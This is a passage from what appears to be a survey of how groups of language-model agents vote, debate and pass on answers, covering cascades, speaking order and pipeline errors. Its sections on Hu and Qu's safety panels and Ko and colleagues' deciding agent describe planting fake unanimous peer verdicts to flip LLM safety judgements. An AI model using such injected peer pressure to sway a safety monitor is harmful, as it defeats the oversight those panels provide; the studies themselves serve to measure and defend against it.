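| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.3% | 34.3% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.7% | 53.9% | 4% | 30% |

Reading the reports cut the group's accuracy by 49 percentage points with two of the models and by 13 with the third. Every agent had formed an opinion before it saw the others', so this procedure resembles a blind vote followed by revision. An independent first round is therefore not enough to prevent revision from lowering accuracy.

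In the sessions, a data feed supplied financial results from after the simulated date, which was conspicuous but harmless. Most reports mentioned this anomaly, and the summary listed the components that more than one agent had flagged. Agents that had read the summary often kept their own suspect but added the analyst that used the feed. In 82% of votes with GPT-OSS 120B, the agent kept the culprit and added an innocent component. If seven of twelve agents name the culprit and all twelve add the analyst, the analyst wins twelve votes to seven.

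The agents' votes still depended on their private evidence, so this is not a cascade in the strict sense. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note that an agent that can name several suspects can conform without giving up its own judgment. They suggest asking for a single root cause, or removing the list of components that several agents flagged, but have tested neither. The data feed's anomaly also makes TradingAgents an unusually hard case. In the other two test systems, which had no comparable distraction, the changes in the group's accuracy were small and not statistically significant.

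On Who&When, a set of 121 failures in systems of two to four agents, sharing votes made individual votes more accurate but barely changed the group's accuracy. With GPT-OSS 120B, the percentage of votes that named the exact component at fault rose from 20% to 36%, and unanimity rose from 23% to 69%, but the group's accuracy rose only from 47.9% to 49.6%. The additional correct votes must have come mostly in cases the group already got right, and when agents shared a mistake, they could no longer outvote it.

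On TradingAgents, having every agent read all the reports used 7% to 28% more tokens than independent voting, depending on the model, and made the group less accurate. Adding a stage in which agents questioned one another raised token use to four to six times that of independent voting, and accuracy was still at least 17 points lower.

### Why a majority cannot undo a shared influence

Majority voting works because the other voters can outvote a few mistaken ones. If all voters read the same misleading message, the mistaken ones may no longer be a minority. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) measures this effect in panels that decide whether content is unsafe.

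Six open-weight models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, judged items from six safety datasets. Each model first judged an item alone, then judged it again after a message in which six simulated peers either all gave the wrong label or all abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe.

The table shows how often they flagged harmless items. Hu and Qu calculated the last column from each model's own error rate, assuming the models' errors were independent.

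| What the models saw | Average model | Panel | Panel, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six peers who gave the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

When the models judged alone, the panel did worse than predicted because they tended to misjudge the same items. These correlated errors don't explain the failure under wrong labels, where the calculation with independent errors also gives 100%. The message made most of the models flag almost every harmless item, and four votes are enough to flag an item, so a majority vote couldn't help.

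When voters err independently and each is wrong more than half the time, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong majority decision. If 101 such voters are each wrong 56.5% of the time, the majority is wrong about 91% of the time.

Even an occasional misleading history limits how accurate a large panel can be. Suppose the visible votes favor the wrong answer on 15% of questions. Each agent that sees them is wrong 80% of the time on those questions and 20% of the time on the others. A majority vote of eleven agents is then wrong on about 16% of all questions. Adding more agents helps cancel out their individual errors, but it can't bring the error rate below 15% because they all see the same misleading votes.

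Hu and Qu wrote the peers' messages themselves, and in the main test all six peers were wrong. In a real panel, early votes are often right and seldom unanimous. The effect grew with the number of wrong peers, and a single wrong peer raised the rate of switching from safe to unsafe by about 12 percentage points. Abstaining peers also raised the average model's false alarm rate from 36.4% to 56.5%, so asking again with peers present was harmful even when they gave no label to copy.

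When peers disagreed with them, models switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 17% of the time. The panel's miss rate for harmful items therefore rose only slightly, from 6.3% to 7.7%. A tester who inserted only false "safe" votes would have wrongly concluded that this panel resists influence.

In a smaller test with about 40 harmless items from each of three datasets, newer proprietary models varied widely in how often wrong peers changed their correct verdicts, from 8% to 20% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 12% to 58% for GPT-5.4 mini. A builder can run the same test before deployment by recording each agent's error rate when it answers alone and when it sees the history it will see in use. If that history raises most agents' error rates above 50% on some kind of item, changing the voting rule from, say, four of six to five of six will not help much.

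### Saving calls without showing votes

Builders sometimes poll agents in turn to save money, since the later calls may be unnecessary. They can do this without showing agents the earlier votes. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, describe a program that collects blind votes and stops as soon as one answer has a majority of the whole panel.

With nine agents, the program first calls five, then adds one at a time if they don't all agree. It stops once an answer has five votes, because the remaining agents could not outvote it. If no answer gets five votes, all nine agents vote and the most common answer wins. The result is always the same as if all nine had voted blind.

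*EMS* calls the agents with the highest estimated reliability first, because they are the most likely to agree early. It bases the estimate on how often each agent has matched the panel's verdict, or on how closely the new question resembles earlier ones on which the agent matched the verdict. On six sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, it called 32% fewer agents on average, or about six of nine. The largest possible reduction is 44%, because five agents must always vote. The nine models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken.

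Because no agent sees another's vote, the voting order affects only the number of calls. A poor estimate of an agent's reliability wastes calls but can't change the verdict. This matters because Liu and colleagues score agents by their agreement with the panel rather than with the truth, so an agent that is often right alone gets a low score. Agents late in the order also vote only when earlier ones disagree, so they are scored on more contested questions, which may keep their scores low.

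Stopping early also leaves the final margin unknown. A panel that stops at five to nil might have ended nine to nil or five to four. If a builder uses the margin to decide which verdicts a person should review, the program needs to call the remaining agents on at least a sample of questions. A vote that can stop early also takes longer than one in which all agents run at once, although the program can call the first five in parallel.

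### Stopping when more evidence is not worth its cost

*EMS* stops when the remaining votes can't change the result. A program can save more calls by stopping when the remaining votes are unlikely to change it. On the contract panel, a blind poll that stops when one answer leads by two votes needs only 3.4 calls on average. It is right as often as eleven agents with a running tally, because the other calls in the running-tally procedure just produce copies of earlier answers.

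Jain and Krishnamurthy treat the choice of when to stop asking agents for their private observations as a control problem. They prove that the sequence of agents must end in a cascade even if the agents share a limited number of these observations, so the controller aims to delay the cascade for as long as is worthwhile. The group's estimate improves as agents reveal their observations, but each observation carries a penalty, which in their set-up includes a loss of privacy. Once the controller stops asking, later agents follow the public belief.

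Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that, under certain conditions on the signals and costs, the best policy has a threshold. The controller keeps collecting private observations while the public belief is uncertain, and lets the agents herd once the belief passes a set level. If the agents are autonomous, the controller has to offer them an incentive to reveal what they know, but the best policy still has a threshold. The paper also gives a learning algorithm that estimates the threshold by trial and error, even when the accuracy of the signals is unknown.

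The trade-off is easy to calculate for the contract panel if each private observation is a blind vote that requires one model call. This table assumes the builder can keep adding agents with new letters until one answer has the required lead.

| Stop at a lead of | Panel is right | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 12.1 |

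If a wrong verdict is as bad as making 50 calls, the best rule overall is to stop when one verdict leads by three votes. If it is as bad as making 200 calls, the best lead is five. The three-vote rule is also slightly more accurate than a blind majority of eleven, and it uses about two fewer calls on average than polling until six agree. It uses more calls when the case is closer.

Correlated errors would lower the accuracy at each lead. To estimate the true accuracy, a builder can take past cases with known answers, replay the agents' blind votes in random order, and check how often the leading answer was right at each lead.

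Herding matters in Jain and Krishnamurthy's problem because their agents keep acting after the controller stops, for example by classifying further posts. A panel that needs a single verdict can just stop calling agents. As in their system, the contract panel can also have a program keep the tally and decide when to stop, while each agent sees only its letters.

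## Choosing who speaks first

A blind vote has no first speaker, but some groups need one. Agents that discuss a case have to read one another's reasons, and an agent can't check a calculation until another agent has done it. The builder of such a group has to choose a speaking order. A group has a first-speaker bias if speaking early gives an agent extra influence on the group's answer.

### The old rule that juniors speak first

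The Talmud required lower-ranking judges to give their opinions first in capital cases before the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, before they had heard their superiors. In *Information aggregation in debate*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) asked whether this order brings out the most information.

In their model, experts advise on a yes-or-no question. Each has a private signal, which is more accurate for senior experts. The signals are independent given the truth, and everyone knows how accurate everyone else's signal is. Each expert speaks once, can't prove what it knows, and cares only about its reputation. After the decision, the public learns the truth and judges each expert by its advice.

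An expert with this motive names the answer most likely to be right, given its own signal and what it has heard. The agents in the 1992 model do the same, so the results also apply to language-model agents that have no reputation to protect and only try to be right.

If the most accurate expert speaks first, the others may copy it, and the group loses the information they had. If the others speak first and agree, their combined answers may outweigh the most accurate expert's own judgment, so it copies them. The next table shows both effects in small versions of the contract panel, assuming that the company knows each agent's accuracy and weighs the answers accordingly.

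| Accuracy of the agents | Panel is right, most accurate first | Panel is right, least accurate first |
|---|---|---|
| One at 70%, two at 65% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Two at 68%, two at 60% | 72.4% | 68.6% |
| Two at 68%, two at 57% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

In the first panel, once the 70% agent has spoken, neither 65% agent has enough evidence to contradict it, so the panel does no better than that agent alone. If the 65% agents go first, both reveal their signals. If those signals agree, together they are stronger evidence than the 70% agent's signal. If they conflict, the 70% agent decides.

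When two 60% agents in the second panel agree, they are right 69.2% of the time. This is just above 68%, so the first 68% agent copies them, the second does the same, and the panel loses its two best signals.

The third panel illustrates one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's less intuitive results, that better experts can make a committee's decisions worse. With the weakest agents speaking first, the panel is right more often when those agents are 57% accurate than when they are 60% accurate, because at 57% their answers can no longer override the stronger agents' own judgment.

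Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that letting juniors speak first is best only in special circumstances. With five or more experts of nearly equal accuracy, no speaking order reveals all the relevant information. They also acknowledge that simultaneous reports sometimes work better than any speaking order. In all three panels above, a blind vote weighted by accuracy matches the better of the two orders.

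A later thesis, *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, studies just two experts of this kind and finds that the senior should generally speak first. One reason applies when the starting odds favour one answer. If they favour yes by two to one, a junior who goes first and is right 65% of the time will say yes whatever its signal, so its answer adds no information. If a senior who is right 70% of the time goes first and says no, the odds become nearly even, and the junior's answer will depend on its signal. The thesis also finds that the decision maker does better still when the experts choose when to speak.

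These results depend on experts knowing one another's accuracy. Language-model agents rarely have information about which model wrote an answer, so they may defer too much to a weak first speaker or too little to a strong one.

### One strong agent and two weak ones

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested speaking order in debates among three agents, two running on the same weaker model and one on a stronger model. They paired each of five weaker models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, with each of two stronger ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash (both since overtaken by newer models). Each of the ten combinations answered 798 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems), and MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which cover many academic subjects.

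The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and each read everything the others had said so far, so only the first speaker's opening answer was independent. The strong agent spoke either before both weak agents or after them. The majority of the agents' final answers became the group's answer.

To measure influence, Xu and colleagues also asked each model every question alone. They used only the questions on which the strong and weak models disagreed and the group adopted one of their two answers. These made up about 45% of all questions. The strong agent's influence is the share of these questions on which the group adopted the strong model's answer.

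| Question set | Influence, strong agent first | Influence, strong agent last | Group accuracy, strong agent first | Group accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2% | 63.2% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 74.8% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

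In all 40 combinations of models and question sets, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first. The group was more accurate with the strong agent first in 30 of the 40 and less accurate in eight. Speaking order affected influence more when the agents were closer in ability. On average, the strong agent scored 21 points higher than the weak one when each worked alone, and speaking first raised its influence by 21 points. For a lead of 11 points, the estimated increase in influence is 25 points.

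The strong models answered 62.3% of the questions correctly alone, and the weak ones 41.3%. The group beat the strong agent working alone by 6.5 points when that agent spoke first and by 4.1 points when it spoke last, so speaking last reduced the gain by about a third. Some of the gain may not come from the other agents, because the strong agent answered four times in a debate but only once alone.

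The team would probably have scored much lower with a blind majority vote than with either speaking order. Two copies of the same model at temperature zero nearly always give the same answer, so they would outvote the strong agent and the group would score about 41%. Blind voting works well on the contract panel because the agents are equally accurate and each has different evidence. A team like this one needs to weight the votes or give the agents a chance to persuade one another.

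The copies also help explain why putting the weak agents first worked badly here, although that order can be the best in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model. In that model the first speakers' signals are independent, whereas here the strong agent receives two votes against its own that together carry little more information than one vote.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of speaking late from the effect of being outnumbered. A strong agent that spoke last had usually read two matching answers before giving its own, while the first weak agent to follow a strong one had read only one. Having the strong agent speak between the two weak ones would help separate these effects, but Xu and colleagues did not test that order.

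### Making the last speaker less agreeable

Xu and colleagues then kept the strong agent last and tried to restore its influence with personality prompts based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. To make an agent less agreeable, they told it to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. To make it more agreeable, they told it to accommodate others' reasoning and favour compromise.

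| Prompt | Change in the strong agent's influence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.6 points | +1.6 points |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | +12.6 | +0.8 |

A strong agent prompted to be less agreeable recovered almost half of the influence it had lost by speaking last, and the group recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy. For example, one debate asked what determines the dimensions of a machine key, the small part that locks a wheel to a shaft. The strong agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly chose the shaft's diameter when it worked alone. In the debate, both weak agents first chose the thickness of the key. The strong agent immediately gave the same answer without mentioning the shaft, and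 no agent changed its answer afterwards. With the less agreeable prompt, the strong agent chose the shaft's diameter and criticised the other answer, and both weak agents switched in the next round.

Giving the strong agent more influence did not always make the group more accurate, because the strong agent is sometimes wrong when a weak one is right. Suppose the strong agent and the weak agents disagree on 100 questions, and the strong agent is right on 60 of them and the weak agents on 20. A group that always adopts the strong agent's answer gets 60 right, while a group that sides with the weak agents on the 20 questions they got right, and with the strong agent on the other 80, gets 80 right.

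The effect of speaking order fits this explanation. On about 45% of the questions, speaking first raised the strong agent's influence by 21 points, which amounts to roughly nine questions in every hundred overall. Accuracy rose by only two questions in every hundred. Given how much more often the strong model was right, it would have risen by about four if those nine had been typical disagreements. A strong agent that speaks last may therefore give up its answer more often when that answer is doubtful, as expected from the confidence tests by Cho and colleagues.

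When the weak agents were also more agreeable, the strong agent gained even more influence, but accuracy was 0.9 points lower than when only the strong agent had a prompt. Xu and colleagues suggest that the weak agents gave up useful objections. They report no significance test for the accuracy difference, so it could be partly due to chance.

They also tested prompts for extraversion. These mainly changed how much agents wrote, and did not consistently shift influence toward either more or less extraverted agents. But accuracy fell by more than two points whether the strong agent was more extraverted or less. This suggests that a personality prompt may itself lower accuracy, whatever the trait. The comparison group had no personality prompt, so a prompt that set every trait to neutral would have been a better control.

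If a builder knows which agent is strongest, letting it speak first is simpler than changing its personality with a prompt, and gave slightly higher accuracy (68.8% compared with 68.1%). The prompt is more useful when the strong agent has to speak last, for example because it reviews the others' work. It is only one of several ways to make an agent resist the others' influence, and giving it to the wrong agent is risky. Making the weak agents less agreeable lowered the group's accuracy by 2.4 points.

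### Speaking early and appearing late in the prompt

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that solutions placed later in an agent's prompt had more influence, which looks like the opposite of a first-speaker bias. In their debates, up to ten agents first answered independently. Each agent then read the others' solutions, one after another in its prompt, and answered again.

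Sorting the solutions so that the correct ones came last raised accuracy on a set of logic puzzles. With ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 70.4% in the usual order to 81.8%. With GPT-4o mini, it rose from 87.2% to 90.4%. This shows how much position alone can matter, although nobody can use this order in practice because it requires knowing the answer.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more extreme test on three puzzles, giving Qwen2.5-7B up to 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions to the same puzzle. When the model read only the 40 correct solutions, it was right at least 98% of the time. Adding ten incorrect solutions at the end reduced this to between 20% and 52%. With all 80 solutions, the model was right at most 4% of the time if the incorrect ones came last, and at least 78% of the time if the correct ones came last. This is a small model reading a very long prompt, so the effect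 may be weaker with a few short answers.

Zhang and colleagues changed where independent solutions appeared in a text, while Xu and colleagues changed whose answers each agent read before giving its own. The second change also affects what the later agents write. In the debate about the machine key, the strong agent's answer came last in the text that the weak agents read in round two. That position should have helped it, but the strong agent had already adopted the weak agents' answer, so the text did not mention the shaft. When the less agreeable agent kept its answer, that answer came last in the text and the weak agents adopted it. Speaking first can therefore protect an agent's answer from the influence of others, while a late position in the prompt can help an answer that its agent has kept.

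The effect of position in a prompt varies. In the tests by Cho and colleagues, models changed their answers more often when the disagreeing peers came first, which suggests that earlier positions had more influence. A builder who doesn't know which positions influence a model most can shuffle the answers separately for each agent. Each agent may still give some answers too much weight, but no single agent's answer will have the most influential position in every prompt.

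Zhang and colleagues propose a different method for real use. After each round, a program counts how many agents share each answer and places the most widely shared one last. This improved on ordinary debate for most models and tasks, by up to 9.6 points. However, it puts the majority's answer in the most influential position whether or not it is right. Where the gains were largest, a simple majority of independently sampled answers did about as well or better:

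| Model and task | Ordinary debate | Most shared answer last | Majority of independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 41.2% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, logic | 76.0% | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometry | 65.2% | 74.8% | 74.0% |

In these cases, the new order mostly made up for accuracy that the debate itself had lost.

### Starting a debate or a negotiation

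First speakers also have an advantage on questions without a right answer. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026), two copies of a model argued for and against a position on a controversial topic until one convinced the other. The copy that spoke first won 68% to 69% of debates for Llama 3.1 405B, 66% for GPT-OSS 120B, and 58% to 62% for Mistral Small 24B.

The first speaker's advantage can't come from having the better arguments on its side, because the experimenters assigned the sides and the advantage appeared whichever side started. In some of the debates, one agent was deliberately rude, which also affected who won, so the exact rates may not hold for ordinary discussions. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold link the advantage to models' tendency to agree with what they read. A builder who uses debates to compare two options can run each debate twice, with a different side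 starting each time. With Llama, the side in favour won 69% of the debates it started and 32% of those it didn't, or about half overall.

Speaking first did not give agents a better result in a cooperative scheduling task. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents arranged meetings that each involved three of them. Each agent had access to one person's private calendar, and moving existing appointments carried a penalty. The seven models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

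After each meeting, the experimenters asked every agent how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and counted changes toward the truth as lost privacy. One unit of lost privacy corresponds to one calendar slot. First speakers gave away 4.71 units on average, and later speakers 3.78. First speakers disclosed more with all seven models, though the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 4 Maverick. The avoidable cost of moving appointments was nearly the same, at 1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for the rest.

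Zou and colleagues explain that the first speaker has to propose or rule out times before it sees how much the others will reveal. The first agent in a cascade also reveals more than later ones. This helps on the contract panel, because the company wants to know what every agent found. When agents represent people with competing interests, the first speaker gives up some privacy, so it is fairer to share the role.

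### When nobody knows which agent is best

A builder can often find out which agent is strongest by testing each one alone on past cases with known answers. If one model is right 62% of the time and another 41%, as in the average pair in Xu and colleagues' experiment, testing both on 50 cases will identify the better one about 98% of the time. If the models are only five points apart, the same test will identify the better one about 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues' teams would have averaged 67.6% accuracy if the speaking order had been picked at random, so knowing which agent to put first added 1.2 points.

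If testing is impractical, letting all agents answer in parallel before they read one another's answers avoids the problem of a first speaker. But the order of the answers in the next prompt still matters, and several copies of a weak model can still outvote a better one. Outvoting is harder to prevent when nobody knows which agents are weak, but the builder can at least give one shared vote to copies of the same model that have read the same material.

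When agents must speak in turn, the builder can have each one write down its own answer before it reads the others. The last speaker in Xu and colleagues' debates never did this, so the answer it would have given alone could go unrecorded. Ni and Zou's tests with hidden first answers showed that whether agents stick to what they wrote depends on the model.

Rotating the first speaker from one case to the next prevents any one agent from dominating a whole series of decisions, and keeps the group's worst agent from starting every time. But each verdict still depends on which agent spoke first. Rotating between the rounds of one discussion probably helps less, because the first speaker has already influenced the others by the end of round one. Xu and colleagues kept the same order in all four rounds, so their experiment doesn't test this. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference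 in accuracy between a fixed and a random order, but their agents had all answered independently first.

Repeating the whole procedure in several random orders and taking the majority verdict does help with a single case. On the contract panel, 84% of speaking orders lead to the right verdict, but the majority of three runs is right 93% of the time and the majority of five is right 97% of the time. With enough runs, the result approaches what a blind majority would have decided. However, three runs take 33 calls and five take 55, while a blind vote on the same letters takes 11 and gives the right verdict every time.

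Running a group again in different speaking orders is therefore worthwhile mainly when its agents have to interact, for example to build on one another's findings. If the verdict changes with the order, the builder can send the case to a person, along with the first answer from each run, which no other agent influenced.

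## Choosing what agents pass on and how long they discuss

An agent on the contract panel could pass on its verdict alone, its verdict with reasons, or the letters themselves. A verdict alone can start a cascade because it doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it was. If agents pass on the letters, each batch moves the public log-odds by one step, however the agents vote, so a cascade can't start.

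If the agents had shared their letters in the run where the panel wrongly voted ten to one, every agent from agent 6 onwards would have correctly voted yes. The first four batches move the log-odds two steps towards no, agent 5's batch brings them back to one step, and agent 6's brings them to zero. The last agent reads all eleven batches and, over many panels, is right 92.2% of the time, the same as a blind majority.

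Agents read far less when they vote blind than when they share evidence, and sharing has no advantage over blind voting if every piece of evidence is independent and equally strong. Sharing helps when some pieces are much stronger than others, or when pieces are informative only in combination.

### What people do with guesses and with evidence

*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of seeing others' choices and seeing their evidence. The 606 participants tried to work out whether an urn held six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. The main groups had eight members and played for twenty rounds. In each round, everyone guessed the mix and then saw a new ball drawn from the urn. A table on the screen showed each participant everything they had seen so far, so they didn't have to remember it.

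| What people saw besides their own balls | Accuracy of Bayesian players in the last round | How people did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | Least accurate |
| The others' guesses | 90% | About 5 points better than with nothing in early rounds, 10 in later ones |
| The others' balls | over 99% | Better than with guesses |
| The others' balls and guesses | over 99% | About 5 points better than with balls alone |

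The first three rows follow the theory, since guesses carry some information and the balls they are based on carry more. The effect of group size also fits the theory. Groups of eight did better than groups of four when they saw both balls and guesses, but no better when they saw only guesses.

The last row is the surprise, because someone who can see all the balls learns nothing more about the urn from the guesses. Agranov and colleagues explain it by people's mistakes in reading the balls. When red and green were nearly level, people who saw only balls picked the colour that was ahead 73% of the time, and those who also saw guesses did so 79% of the time. When one colour was far ahead, people mostly ignored the guesses. A simple model reproduces this:

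log-odds of guessing red = β × S + γ × A

S is red's lead over green, scaled down as the number of balls grows. A is +1 or −1, depending on what one randomly chosen member guessed in the previous round. When S is near zero, A determines the guess.

All the sessions with balls alone were online, while half of those with both were in a laboratory. People who saw both did about equally well in either setting, so the location probably doesn't explain the gap. Unlike in a one-pass panel, new balls kept arriving during the game and could gradually weaken a wrong consensus.

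Seeing votes next to the evidence could likewise help an agent that misreads a long file. But this depends on the other agents making different mistakes, and copies of one model often make the same ones.

### Evidence that only makes sense when combined

Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to test whether a group pools what its members know. The facts everyone has point to a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts known to only one member each. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave such tasks to groups of language-model agents in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*.

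In one task, a disaster is coming and four agents choose whether to send villagers over a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up North Hill on foot. All four know that a mudslide blocks the driveway to North Hill. Each also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that, according to a report from the truck, a fire is blocking all traffic. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, although the river level and the truck's route look harmless on their own.

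Sharing verdicts doesn't help here, because an agent that knows only the river level will vote for the wrong place. Sharing reasons may not help much either, because an agent explaining its choice has little cause to mention a fact that seemed irrelevant to it.

The agents first chose alone, then spoke in turn for 15 rounds and chose again. Nobody told them that they held different facts. The table gives the average share of agents who chose correctly in three evacuation tasks of this kind.

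| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, each agent has part of the facts | 1.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1, each agent has all the facts | 43.3% | 68.9% |
| People, each has part of the facts | 19.8% | 15.6% |

Groups recovered some of the hidden evidence through discussion, but after 15 rounds they still did much worse than a single agent with all the facts. Li and colleagues found the same gap with five other models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, and with six tasks from earlier studies of people. Across 54 combinations of model and task, discussion significantly improved accuracy in about 41%, and agents with all the facts did better than agents that discussed partial facts in 87%. In one task, GPT-4.1 agents were almost never right after discussing partial facts but always right when they had all the facts.

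A blind vote would fail on these tasks because each agent's own evidence favors a wrong answer. Only about four of the 360 first choices by GPT-4.1 agents with partial facts were right, so nearly every group started with no correct member. Hiding votes helps when the agents' own evidence favors the right answer on average.

The evidence that groups agreed too early is indirect. Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 agents to be more or less cooperative. Of the agents told to seek consensus, 17.8% ended up right, compared with 33.9% of those told to reject all attempts at agreement. Li and colleagues conclude that conflict improves individual reasoning, but agents choosing at random among the three options would be right 33.3% of the time. Four agents that refuse to agree will also tend to spread over the options, which would explain why none of the groups told to reject agreement had a correct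 majority. Correct majorities were most common with moderately cooperative prompts, but even then the rate was only 20%. These results are consistent with agreeable agents settling on a wrong answer, but they don't show that conflict helps agents find the right one.

### How an error travels down a pipeline

In a pipeline, each agent passes on text that may contain false claims. *Hallucination Cascade* tracks individual claims through chains of two or three agents that write about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. It treats each response as a list of claims and uses reference facts and a language-model judge to score each claim from 0 to 1, where higher means less factual support.

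These are the averages for the 250 chains of three agents. The middle row follows from the paper's averages for each model and each chain length.

| Position | Model | Unsupported-claim score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.3 | 0.422 | 78.9% |
| Second | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.352 | 78.3% |
| Third | Llama-3-70B | 0.272 | 76.9% |

The score fell by about a third along the chain, so errors did not accumulate in this case, but factual accuracy also fell slightly. Changes to individual claims help explain this. From one agent to the next, 54.6% of claims became better supported and 7.3% became worse. Another 15.2% disappeared or changed for the worse through overcorrection. Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the average score, but deleting true claims as well makes the text less informative.

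The share of unsupported claims that passed through unchanged fell from 24.7% at the first handover to 17.9% at the second. The averages for each position exactly match those for each model, so each model always held the same position. The drop may therefore come from the way Llama, the third model, writes rather than from its place in a longer chain. Running the same models in a different order would distinguish the effect of the model from that of its position.

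In the financial pipeline of *The Hallucination Snowball*, late checking hardly helped because the reviewer never saw the sources. In the three-agent chain, every agent saw the original question and all the earlier text, and the topics were ones a model can check from its training. Whether a handover removes errors therefore seems to depend on what the receiving agent can check them against. A single agent that could read retrieved documents reached 79.8% factual accuracy, higher than the three-agent chain, but its unsupported-claim score was also higher, at 0.333.

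### What sways the agent that decides

Many systems end with one agent that reads the others' answers and decides. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number, ability and writing style of its peers affect such an agent. The deciding agent read five answers in random order, each with a one-sentence reason. Some peers were told to argue for the same wrong option, and the rest answered honestly.

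The table shows how often the deciding agent was right. The questions in the last column don't contain enough information to answer, so the right response is "unknown".

| Wrong peers out of five | GPT-4o, science and mathematics | Gemma 3 12B, science and mathematics | o4-mini, ambiguous questions about race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 38.2% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 37.8% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 34.2% | 98.6% |
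| 3 | 41.2% | 20.3% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 10.3% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 0.5% | 27.8% |

One or two wrong peers had a limited effect on accuracy, but it usually dropped sharply once wrong peers formed a majority. The reasoning model, o4-mini, resisted a wrong majority no better than the other models. On the science and mathematics questions, GPT-4o scored 46.8% alone and 53.8% with five honest peers, so the peers' reasons could also help.

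These figures probably overstate how easily a deciding agent gives in. Its instructions were to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its choice, so an agent that goes along with five matching answers may just be following instructions. It also had no answer of its own in view, and Ni and Zou's tests showed that this can matter a lot.

More capable peers misled the agent more, although nobody told it which model wrote what. With three wrong peers, a deciding agent running on Qwen2.5 7B got 29.9% of a set of academic questions right when the peers ran on the same model and 22.6% when they ran on Qwen2.5 14B. GPT-4o peers did slightly less harm than the 14B ones, leaving accuracy at 25.2%. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents find arguments from their own model family more persuasive.

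A single wrong peer misled the models more when it gave a longer reason. Lengthening the reason from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered the 7B model's score on questions about social bias by 3 to 4 points. The 14B model's score fell by about 10 points when the question contained the facts needed to answer it, but hardly fell when it didn't. A longer reason normally contains more arguments, so length alone may not be the cause, but the right answer was the same in every version.

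Rhetorical style had a less consistent effect. The 14B model did worse on academic questions when three wrong peers claimed expertise or imitated careful logic. On the ambiguous questions about social bias, every style, including emotional language, lowered its score, by up to 7 points. The 7B model did no worse when peers used any of these styles than when they gave plain reasons. Agents that follow arguments better may also be more easily persuaded by bad arguments that are well written.

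Reasons given with a verdict can therefore help the reader check it, but they can also mislead the reader. Requiring every agent to use the same format and length would at least remove the advantage of writing more.

### Whether discussion adds anything to a vote

In the usual multi-agent debate, agents answer independently, read one another's answers and reasons, revise over several rounds and then vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effects of voting and debate and found that voting alone accounted for most of the gain across seven benchmarks.

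They argue theoretically that debate by itself doesn't raise an agent's expected accuracy. In a simple example, an agent's belief is an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent draws a ball to choose its answer, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five peers' answers and adds a matching ball for each. If the peers hold the same belief, three of their five answers are right on average. The urn then has an average of nine right balls out of fifteen, which is still 60%.

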